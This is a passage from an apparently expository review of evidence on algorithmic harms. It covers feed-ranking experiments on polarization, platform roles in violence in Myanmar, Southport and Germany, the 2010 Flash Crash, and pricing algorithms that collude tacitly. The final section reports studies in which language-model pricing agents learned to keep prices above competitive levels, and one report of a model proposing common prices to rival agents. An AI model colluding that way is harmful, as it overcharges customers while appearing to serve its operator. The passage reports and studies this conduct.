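The three experiments conflict less than they seem to. Switching ranking off did not measurably change political attitudes in either of the two experiments that tested it. Two differences still need explaining: reranking hostile posts affected feelings while removing the ranking did not, and switching ranking on had an effect that switching it off did not undo.

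Removing the ranking changes many things at once, and some of them may cancel out. On Facebook it brought more political content but less incivility. It also leaves most hostile posts in the feed, because people follow accounts that post plenty of them. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues suggests that switching ranking off would have cut the share of political posts hostile to the other side by about a sixth. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by nine-tenths. If the effect on feelings is proportional to the cut, a reduction of a sixth would warm them by about 0.4 degrees, which is less than the Facebook experiment could reliably detect. This estimate is rough because it combines different platforms, years and definitions of hostility, but it shows that both results could be correct.

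The platforms also differ. Political posts made up about half of what Gauthier's participants saw on X, but only about 14% of what the comparison group saw on Facebook in 2020. X's ranking in 2023 also tilted the feed towards conservative posts, raising their share from 14.6% to 17.1%, and cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. A platform with a different owner or different users might shift opinions the other way, or not at all.

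Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between turning ranking on and turning it off to the accounts that people follow. For example, a man might follow 50 accounts that together write 150 posts a day. He switches to the ranked feed and follows five activists he finds there, who each post ten times a day. If he then returns to the chronological feed, a quarter of its 200 daily posts will come from activists he found through ranking.

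Data on which accounts people followed fit this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end of the experiment. The experimenters calculated what each person's chronological feed would have contained at that point, and the switched group's feeds had 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on the types of accounts they followed. The same thing may have happened on Facebook, where participants who switched to a chronological feed kept the friends and pages they had added while using the ranked feed.

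A competing explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. The chronological feed was not the default, so those who began on it had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues weighted the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that they could not match on unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. Switching the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people would be a better test.

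A larger, later experiment supports the idea that changing the content of feeds can change feelings slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The effect on the index is slightly below the 0.032 that the 2020 Facebook experiment was designed to detect, so that experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, which weakens the evidence, although Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed.

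### Individual and collective effects

All of these experiments changed the feeds of thousands of people and left the rest of the platform as it was. The participants' friends kept reading and sharing as before, and politicians kept writing for the ordinary ranking. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's 2018 formula for its negative posts was responding to a change in everybody's feed, and would probably not have changed its tone if the formula had affected only 1,256 readers.

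Interference can hide much of a ranking's effect, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a new ranking makes each user who gets it one degree warmer towards the other party. Feelings also spread, so each person picks up half of the average change among their friends, who now post and talk a little more kindly. If only one person gets the new ranking, that person becomes one degree warmer and almost nothing else changes. If everybody gets it, the effect builds up as in the gain formula with g equal to 0.5, and each person becomes two degrees warmer. The table shows the cases in between, where the platform gives the new ranking to randomly chosen users.

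| Share of users with the new ranking | Change in users with it | Change in users without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 2.0 | – | – |

An experiment that compares users with and without the new ranking finds a difference of one degree, but giving everyone the ranking would produce a change of two degrees. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to two. If people picked up nine-tenths of their friends' change instead of half, the experiment would still find one degree, but the full effect would be ten.

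The collective effect can also be smaller than the individual one. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, people who lost their audience might learn to provoke others in ways that the software did not detect. The navigation apps in Braess's network are a more extreme case. Each user gained from having the app, but everyone was worse off once all of them had it. The effect measured on individuals is therefore not a minimum for the collective effect.

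Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone. They argue that less polarized users share less polarizing posts, and that users would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but they say their design cannot estimate such effects. Milli and colleagues similarly note that the 2020 experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people write.

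Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarization is 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments could measure, after allowing for the longer time people spend on social media, the influence of their friends and several other differences. The experiments cannot rule out an effect of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, and multiplying that limit by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 or 0.6. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations since 1978. Cunningham also says the experiments are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise, but that would require a factor of more than 35.

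He doubts that it did, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent trend. Social media's collective effect could still be much larger than its individual effect, even if it isn't the main cause of polarization.

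### Randomizing whole communities

To measure the collective effect, experimenters would have to randomize groups of people who mostly influence one another. A platform could choose 20 of 40 countries at random, introduce a new ranking for everyone there, and compare average feelings in the two sets of countries a year later. Most of a user's friends would then have the same ranking, and national politicians would be writing for an audience that all had it. The comparison would include the spread of feelings between friends and the ways people who write posts adapt to the ranking.

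Towns or online communities would provide more groups to compare, but friendships cross their borders and well-known authors write for all of them. Experimenters could partly account for the friendships by varying the share of people treated from group to group. In the example above, untreated people in a half-treated town would become half a degree warmer, while people in a town with no treatment would not change. That half degree is the spillover, which an experiment within a single town cannot detect. The experiment would still not show how authors adapt unless the treatment reached most of their readers.

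Assigning whole countries makes the estimate less precise, because each country counts as one observation, as each chart did in the music experiment. Suppose national averages drift apart by about two degrees in a year for unrelated reasons, such as elections and scandals. With 20 countries in each set, the difference between the two averages would have a typical error of about 0.6 degrees. The experiment could detect an effect of two degrees, but it would often miss an effect of one, even with millions of users in every country.

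None of the experiments described here randomized whole communities. The earlier field experiments on feeds that Stray and colleagues review also treated individual users. Outside researchers could not run a community-wide trial with browser extensions, because these reach only volunteers. A platform could run such a trial, and may have done so without publishing the results.

Companies change the ranking for whole populations, but usually without a random comparison group. Facebook did so in 2018 and again with its emergency measures in 2020. Bagchi and colleagues could only compare the months before and after the election, which differed in much more than the ranking.

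## Case reports of violence spread through platforms

Most evidence about platforms and violence comes from case reports, because no ethics committee would let researchers test whether a feed can lead people to attack their neighbours. In a case report, investigators start from an outbreak of violence and trace the people, organisations and software that may have contributed to it. They can often document who posted something and how widely it spread, but they usually have to infer whether the post changed what anybody did.

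### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) held the military primarily responsible but called the role of social media significant. About 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

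Some of the material on Facebook was deliberate military propaganda. In August 2018 the company banned the army's commander-in-chief and other officers. It also removed pages that looked like independent news and opinion but promoted the military's messages. The accounts and pages it took down had almost 12 million followers.

Ordinary users spread rumours too. In July 2014 a false report that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman circulated on Facebook, with help from a well-known nationalist monk, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. Many who shared it presumably believed it and thought they were warning others. The violence subsided after the authorities imposed a curfew and, by some accounts, blocked Facebook in the city. Because they took both steps at about the same time, nobody can tell which one worked.

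The evidence about ranking is weaker. Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* argued that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted content inciting violence against the Rohingya, and Amnesty said the algorithms contributed substantially to the atrocities. Showing amplification requires a baseline, but the UN mission regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The leaked weights from Facebook's 2018 ranking change cannot provide one, because the change came after the 2017 attacks. It is reasonable to suspect that a feed built around engagement gave hateful posts extra reach, but how much they gained in Myanmar is unknown.

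Even an exact figure would not establish whether Facebook contributed to the violence. Soldiers did most of the killing, and generals could deploy them without any viral posts. Facebook may have increased public support for the campaign or encouraged the civilians who joined in. The hatred existed before the platform had a large audience in Myanmar. Buddhists and Muslims had fought in Rakhine State in 2012, when very few people in the country were online.

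Facebook admitted part of the problem. It commissioned an assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, whose *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) describes a minority of users who sought to incite violence in a country where most people were still learning to judge what they read online. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop such users, and said that it had since invested heavily in staff and technology. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) notes that news outlets treated this as a confession, and calls the assessment anodyne. Warofka conceded that Facebook had failed to control misuse by others, whereas Amnesty claims that Facebook's own software promoted the content.

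The UN mission asked platforms to allow an independent examination of how people had used them to incite violence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* (2018). Facebook (2018) later updated its announcement of the assessment to say that it had begun giving preserved data to UN investigators, who are collecting evidence of international crimes. Their work may establish who posted what, but a study of ranking would also require data on what other users saw.

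### Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in a knife attack in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online were saying the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could publish because the suspect was under 18 and facing trial. Rioting began in Southport that evening and spread to many other towns, where crowds attacked mosques and migrants.

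The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so one person can account for hundreds. Ten of those 12 days came after the first riot, so the total includes posts that the riots prompted. The false name also had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, about 25 times the population of the UK. That figure adds up the followers of accounts that used the name, whether or not those followers saw the posts.

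Two automated features promoted the name directly. X displayed it under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok suggested it under "Others searched for". Such lists create a feedback loop, because searches and posts put a name on the list, which then prompts more searches and posts. TikTok told the committee that it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day, and that it would have liked to be faster. The committee does not say how many people first saw the name through either feature.

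Other online activity involved little or no ranking. People organised riots in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, which deliver every message to all members. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned against blaming social media alone, and asked whether anyone would have blamed carrier pigeons. The comparison fits WhatsApp groups better than X, where ranking affects who sees a post.

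The committee concluded that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, had played a key part in driving the violence. It also acknowledged that a causal link between recommendations and harm is hard to establish, and asked the government to fund a large study. Both can be true because "online activity" covers everything from TikTok's suggestions to WhatsApp groups, so the conclusion could be right even if the algorithms contributed little. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026 and that the government pushed back.

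The companies said they had set up crisis teams and removed posts that broke their rules. Meta said it took down 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and 12,000 for hate speech. These totals do not show how many such posts remained, or how many people had already read the removed ones. X pointed to Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a note on only one of 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts. The companies also argued that harmful content drives advertisers away, and X, Meta and TikTok denied profiting from the unrest. None of them gave the committee the detailed, current description of its ranking system that the committee wanted.

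*An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports no conclusive or compelling evidence that any group or network planned and coordinated the riots. Most participants lived nearby, and many had no previous convictions for disorder. The inspectors hold disaffected individuals, influencers and groups responsible for most of the incitement. They list deprivation, migration policy and falling trust in the police among the main causes. The riots look more like an emergent harm than a plot, but the inspectors might have missed a plot, because they found that the police had gathered poor intelligence on disorder and that many forces never interviewed the people they arrested to find out more.

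HMICFRS also cites a report by the Children's Commissioner for England on children's part in the riots. Many of the children said they decided in a split second to join, out of curiosity or excitement, and others wanted revenge on the police. The commissioner concluded that their accounts did not support blaming online misinformation. However, if each person joins only once a certain number of others have, a boy who joins because 200 people are already in the street can truthfully say that no post influenced him, even if posts brought the first 50. Interviewing participants individually can therefore miss a platform's contribution to the crowd.

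| Link in the chain | Myanmar | Southport |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody published false or hateful material | Documented, including covert military pages | Documented within hours of the attack |
| Other users passed it on | Documented in cases such as Mandalay | Documented |
| Software showed it to more people | Inferred from how ranking generally works | Documented for two features, but not how many people they reached |
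| Seeing it led people to violence | Inferred | Inferred and disputed |

### The missing comparison

Investigators seldom write case reports about rumours that did not lead to violence. Essex Police found online talk of up to 35 protests in its area, established that it was misinformation and told local communities. The force believes that this helped to prevent serious disorder. It may have, but perhaps nobody would have turned up anyway, and there is no way to observe what would have happened if the police had said nothing.

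Estimating a platform's effect requires places or periods that differ in their exposure to it but are otherwise alike. X's list of trends covered the whole country, so it might help to explain why there were riots that week, but not why one town had a riot and a similar town did not. Suppose that riots broke out in 50 of 1,000 towns, and that the false name had reached people in all 1,000. Its presence in the 50 towns with riots would not be strong evidence that it caused them, because it had also reached the 950 towns without riots.

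### Outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found differences in anti-refugee incidents when Facebook or the internet stopped working. They studied 3,335 incidents in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, counting them weekly in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two-thirds of the incidents involved damage to refugees' homes, and others included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

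They measured online hostility by counting each week's posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. The number ranged from 2 to 259. They measured local exposure as the share of each municipality's residents who were active on that page. In weeks with many posts about refugees, incidents increased more in municipalities where this share was high.

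This pattern alone is weak evidence, because a town full of AfD supporters might react just as strongly to the same news on television. An outage helps separate the explanations, since it interrupts Facebook but leaves the news and the townspeople's politics unchanged. The table illustrates the reasoning with invented numbers of incidents per 1,000 municipalities.

| | Quiet week | Week with many posts | Increase |
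|---|---|---|---|
| Few AfD page users, Facebook working | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Many AfD page users, Facebook working | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Few AfD page users, Facebook down | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Many AfD page users, Facebook down | 8 | 10 | 2 |

In this example, municipalities with many AfD page users always have more incidents, even during Facebook outages. But their extra increase of four incidents in weeks with many posts disappears during an outage, whereas it would have remained if television had caused it.

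Müller and Schwarz found this pattern during both nationwide Facebook outages and local internet outages. In their 2019 draft, the local outages fully removed the link between Facebook use and incidents. Other checks also fit their explanation. AfD posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict incidents, and the link was weaker when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election dominated the news. Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook helped to spread hostility that had other sources.

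An earlier draft made headlines in 2018 for reporting that attacks rose by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) objected that the two variables might be essentially the same, or that one might be an effect of the other. For example, hostility to refugees could increase both the number of AfD page users and the number of attacks. Evidence from the outages addresses this objection better than any correlation could.

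Critics also objected to the measure of general Facebook use, which was the number of local users on the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that no municipal data on Facebook use existed and that Nutella's page had no connection with the far right. The researchers could locate 21,915 of its users, or about five per municipality. A measure this noisy usually hides a real effect instead of creating a false one, which weakens the objection. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) relays a more technical complaint from the statistician Dean Eckles that every robustness check in the draft supported its thesis, whereas good checks push an analysis until it fails.

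The small number of outages is a greater concern. Müller and Schwarz's summary statistics imply that nationwide Facebook outages affected only nine of the 111 weeks. Local internet outages affected about 300 combinations of municipality and week, which would include about two incidents if incidents occurred at the average rate. The real number may be higher if outages were more common in large towns, but the result could still depend on very few events. Facebook outages also tend to last hours, so it is surprising that one could cancel the link for a whole week.

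The *Journal of the European Economic Association* published the final version in 2021. The abstract still uses the outages to test cause and effect, but omits the earlier claim that they fully undo the correlation. In a follow-up, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) report that a German law on removing illegal posts reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This result supports the original finding with a different kind of comparison, though it does not come from an independent team.

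Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that Facebook increased the number of attacks in Germany. The size of the increase is much less certain. The outages also don't isolate the effect of ranking, because they interrupted posting, sharing and ranking at once.

### Caused, sped up or made visible

A platform might cause violence that would not otherwise have happened, bring forward violence that was already likely, or only make violence easier to see. The expected effect of an outage differs among these cases. If Facebook only made attacks visible, an outage would not change the actual number of attacks, but it might still reduce the recorded number if journalists learned of some attacks through Facebook. Nearly half of the incidents in Müller and Schwarz's data came from the federal government's answers to parliamentary questions, so repeating the analysis with those alone would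 be a useful check.

If Facebook only made attacks happen sooner, the attacks missing from the week of an outage should occur in the following weeks. A lasting drop in the total would mean that the outage prevented some attacks. Nine nationwide outages are probably too few to show whether attacks were prevented or only delayed.

Making riots happen sooner can also increase the total violence, because police numbers are limited. Britain's police chiefs did not decide to mobilise officers nationally until 5 August 2024, six days after the first riot. Suppose ten towns would each have had a riot eventually, and the police can reinforce two towns a week. If two towns rioted each week for five weeks, the police could reinforce all ten. If all ten riot in one weekend, eight get no reinforcements, their riots last longer, and the footage may encourage people elsewhere.

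Crowds went to mosques in 2024 although nothing true linked the killer to a mosque, which is some evidence that the false story did more than make existing anger visible. But existing hostility to Muslims, or a rumour passed on by word of mouth, could also have led crowds there.

Platform records could narrow this down by showing who saw the false name, when, and whether it came from a friend, a group or a recommendation. A random comparison would be better still. If a platform had kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed, as Twitter once did, about 18 of the 1,804 people arrested by January 2025 should come from that group, assuming they all used the platform and ranking made no difference. Finding only nine would suggest that ranking had doubled a person's chance of taking part, but an increase of a fifth would be impossible to distinguish from luck. The comparison would also miss some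 of the effect, because someone with a chronological feed can still join a crowd that other people's ranked feeds have brought together.

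## Evidence from trading and pricing algorithms

Outside researchers do not know who saw the false name given for the Southport attacker, or when. Financial exchanges keep much better records, listing the price, size, time and both accounts for every trade. Anyone with access to these records can reconstruct a crash second by second, but still has to infer why each trader bought or sold.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

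On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

The crash began in the market for *E-minis*, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each was worth about $55,000. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

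At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's market trading volume, regardless of price, and sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

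Some of the early buyers were *high-frequency traders*, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold only small positions. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, and their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

| Time (p.m., Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
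| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, with fewer than 1,050 contracts left in waiting orders to buy |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes while prices are rising |
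| 3:08 | The E-mini is back to nearly its earlier level |

The selling program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb. But when high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose without any new investors wanting to buy. About 55,000 contracts changed hands in the 14 seconds before the pause. Under the 9% rule, that volume allowed the program to sell about 5,000 more contracts, nearly five times what the remaining buyers had offered to take.

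*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this as a feedback loop in which the program's sales raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The loop would have been weak if other traders had not resold the contracts. If the program sells 100 contracts and nobody resells them, volume rises by 100 and the program sells nine more, a gain of 0.09. If traders resell each contract ten times, volume rises by 1,100 and the program sells 99 more, a gain of 0.99. The official summary does not estimate the actual gain.

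At about 2:45 a separate crisis began in individual shares. Many dealers had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move so that staff could check the cause. Some dealers worried that the data were wrong, and others that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each pause protected the firm that paused, but so many firms withdrew that some shares had no real buyers left. Sell orders then went through at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices as low as one cent that dealers post only to meet their obligation to quote a price.

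More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss because a 50% drop did not meet the 60% threshold.

The pause in the E-mini market stopped all trading there, which gave buyers time to place orders while nobody could sell. When individual dealers paused, others kept selling.

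### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), analysed the trades of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts from 3 to 6 May 2010. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so the classification did not depend on what those accounts did during it. The 16 accounts did 34% of the trading on those three days.

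High-frequency traders usually bought just before the price rose and sold just before it fell. The relationship between their holdings and the price, measured second by second, did not change significantly as prices fell on 6 May. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or 6,000 together with slower intermediaries. But between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed that difference without taking far more risk than usual.

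In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version makes no causal claim, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. This is the safer position, because an analysis of a fall that lasted only 808 seconds could have missed a modest change in traders' behaviour.

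High-frequency traders could also have made the crash worse without changing their behaviour. Selling 2,000 contracts to reduce a position does little harm when there are many buyers, but can push the price down sharply when there are few. The harm a trading strategy does, like that of the booksellers' pricing rules, depends on what others in the market are doing.

### The dispute over the official account

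The sale of 75,000 contracts probably mattered a great deal to the crash, even though it made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading. Most of the day's trading took place at other times, and much of it consisted of intermediaries reselling contracts, so sales by longer-term investors between 2:32 and 2:45 are a better comparison. In those minutes they sold a little over 80,000 contracts, about 35,000 of them through the program, while other longer-term investors bought about 50,000. Without the program, sales would have been about 45,000, fewer than the purchases. This subtraction is only a rough guide because some investors may have bought or sold only in response to the earlier fall in price.

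Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the findings did not convince everyone in the business, and suggests that high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another may be a misleading clue. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several rival analyses. Nanex, a market-data company, argues that the fund company's program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers, which would mean it put less direct pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. Another study found abnormal order patterns in the hours before the crash.

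Deliberate misconduct also occurred in the same market. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

The official report and the 2017 paper are not independent. The regulators relied partly on a preliminary version of the paper, and all of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Both sources are strong evidence of who traded what and when, but neither can show how far prices would have fallen without a given participant. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

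### Tacit collusion

Algorithms can also do harm by keeping prices stable. In *tacit collusion*, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. This is hard to address under competition law because there may be no meeting or message to use as evidence.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which such prices can arise. Two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 each to supply. When both charge the competitive price of about $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about $1.92. The table shows each firm's profit per round if there are 100 potential customers and the firms can charge only these two prices.

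| | B charges $1.92 | B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.92 | A earns $34, B earns $34 | A earns $12, B earns $37 |
| A charges $1.47 | A earns $37, B earns $12 | A earns $22, B earns $22 |

In a single round, each firm earns more by charging $1.47, whatever the other does. But suppose the rounds repeat, and both firms charge $1.92 whenever their prices matched in the previous round and $1.47 whenever they differed. If A cuts its price once, it earns $37 in that round and $22 in the next, when both firms charge $1.47. Their prices then match, so both return to $1.92. Over the two rounds A earns $59, but it would have earned $68 by keeping its price at $1.92.

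Neither firm has to explain this rule to the other. Customers, meanwhile, pay about 31% more than the competitive price.

### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

The programs in the simulation used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a score for every price it could charge after every possible combination of the previous round's prices. It usually charged the price with the highest score, but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on. After each round, it moved the score for the price it had charged towards the sum of the profit it earned and the best score available in the new situation, with that best score slightly discounted.

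The two-price example shows how such scores can lead to punishment. If B already follows the matching rule and A counts each later round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, A's scores will settle at these values:

| Last round's prices | A's score for $1.92 | A's score for $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 680 | 672 |
| Different | 647 | 668 |

A therefore charges $1.92 after their prices match and $1.47 after they differ, the same rule B follows. Nobody programmed A to punish or cooperate. If B also learns by trial and error, it gains nothing by changing its rule either.

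In this example, one program has already learned the rule, but in the simulation both started without one. Calvano and colleagues gave the programs 15 possible prices and found that they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other did the same, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result held under changes in costs, demand and the number of firms.

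One objection is that the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. 500,000 rounds would take about 1,370 years at one price change a day, or less than a year at one a minute. Even at the faster rate, the firm would lose money on random prices while its program learned, and competitors could exploit the program. The firm could train it in a simulation first, but it might then respond badly to real competitors who behaved differently from the simulated ones.

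Keppo and colleagues cite several studies in which small differences in settings, such as how a program explores new prices, changed the outcome. This makes it hard to predict what a particular product will do, but high prices are not limited to one simulation. In experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, Q-learning programs were often more collusive than people in small markets, and markets that mixed people and programs were more collusive than those with only people.

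### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to competitors.

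Among stations that adopted the software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Keppo and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software.

The payoff table suggests why. If only station A has the software, it can quickly match any price cut by station B, so B gains little from cutting. But B responds slowly, so A can undercut it and earn $37 a round for a while. Once both stations have the software, neither can profit from undercutting for long.

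Inferring adoption inevitably puts some stations in the wrong group, though random errors would probably only hide an effect. A more serious problem is that something else may have changed both behaviour and margins. For example, after a local price war ends, two stations might start adjusting their prices differently and also earn more. To reduce this risk, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions across each station's whole brand, which should depend less on local conditions. Their evidence makes weaker competition the most plausible explanation, but it does not show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as those in the simulation did.

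### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was also an AI.

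Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other added that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the profit-focused version, which brought total profits close to the most a monopolist could earn.

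They also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They returned a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let the agent set a price again. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

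The actual retaliation was mild. When a competitor cut its price by ten cents, an agent with the profit-focused instructions cut its own by an average of about one cent in the next round. This seems too little to deter a well-informed seller. Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller who cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 for one round would gain about $7. If the competitor responded with a tenth of that cut and the response then halved each round, the seller would lose only about $3 in later rounds. The agents may have been avoiding a price war that their competitors were unlikely to start. But an average over ordinary rounds could hide a stronger response to large cuts.

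A shopkeeper would struggle to discover the problem by testing one agent. GPT-4 had performed best when Fish and colleagues tested models in a market with a single seller, where the monopoly price is the correct one. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude, the answer was no. Several shopkeepers could therefore adopt such agents in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

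Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, but they report in a 2026 revision that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Keppo and colleagues tested how differences between sellers affect the outcome, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

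| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
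| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or information made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues' results held despite some differences between agents, so variety among agents is not a reliable safeguard. Keppo and colleagues also repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini and found a similar pattern. Explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected that model's behaviour.

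These markets are far simpler than real ones, which may have dozens of products, changing costs and new competitors. Agents in more complex markets may also find other ways to avoid competing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that decided how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. Agents that can exchange messages may collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by Andon Labs, a testing company, that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business.

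There is little field data on language models that set prices, because companies have only recently begun to use them. Fish and colleagues cite a study that found markups grew faster at firms that had adopted any kind of AI pricing. This could reflect weaker competition, but firms with growing markups may also be more likely to invest in such software.

### Where algorithms improve markets

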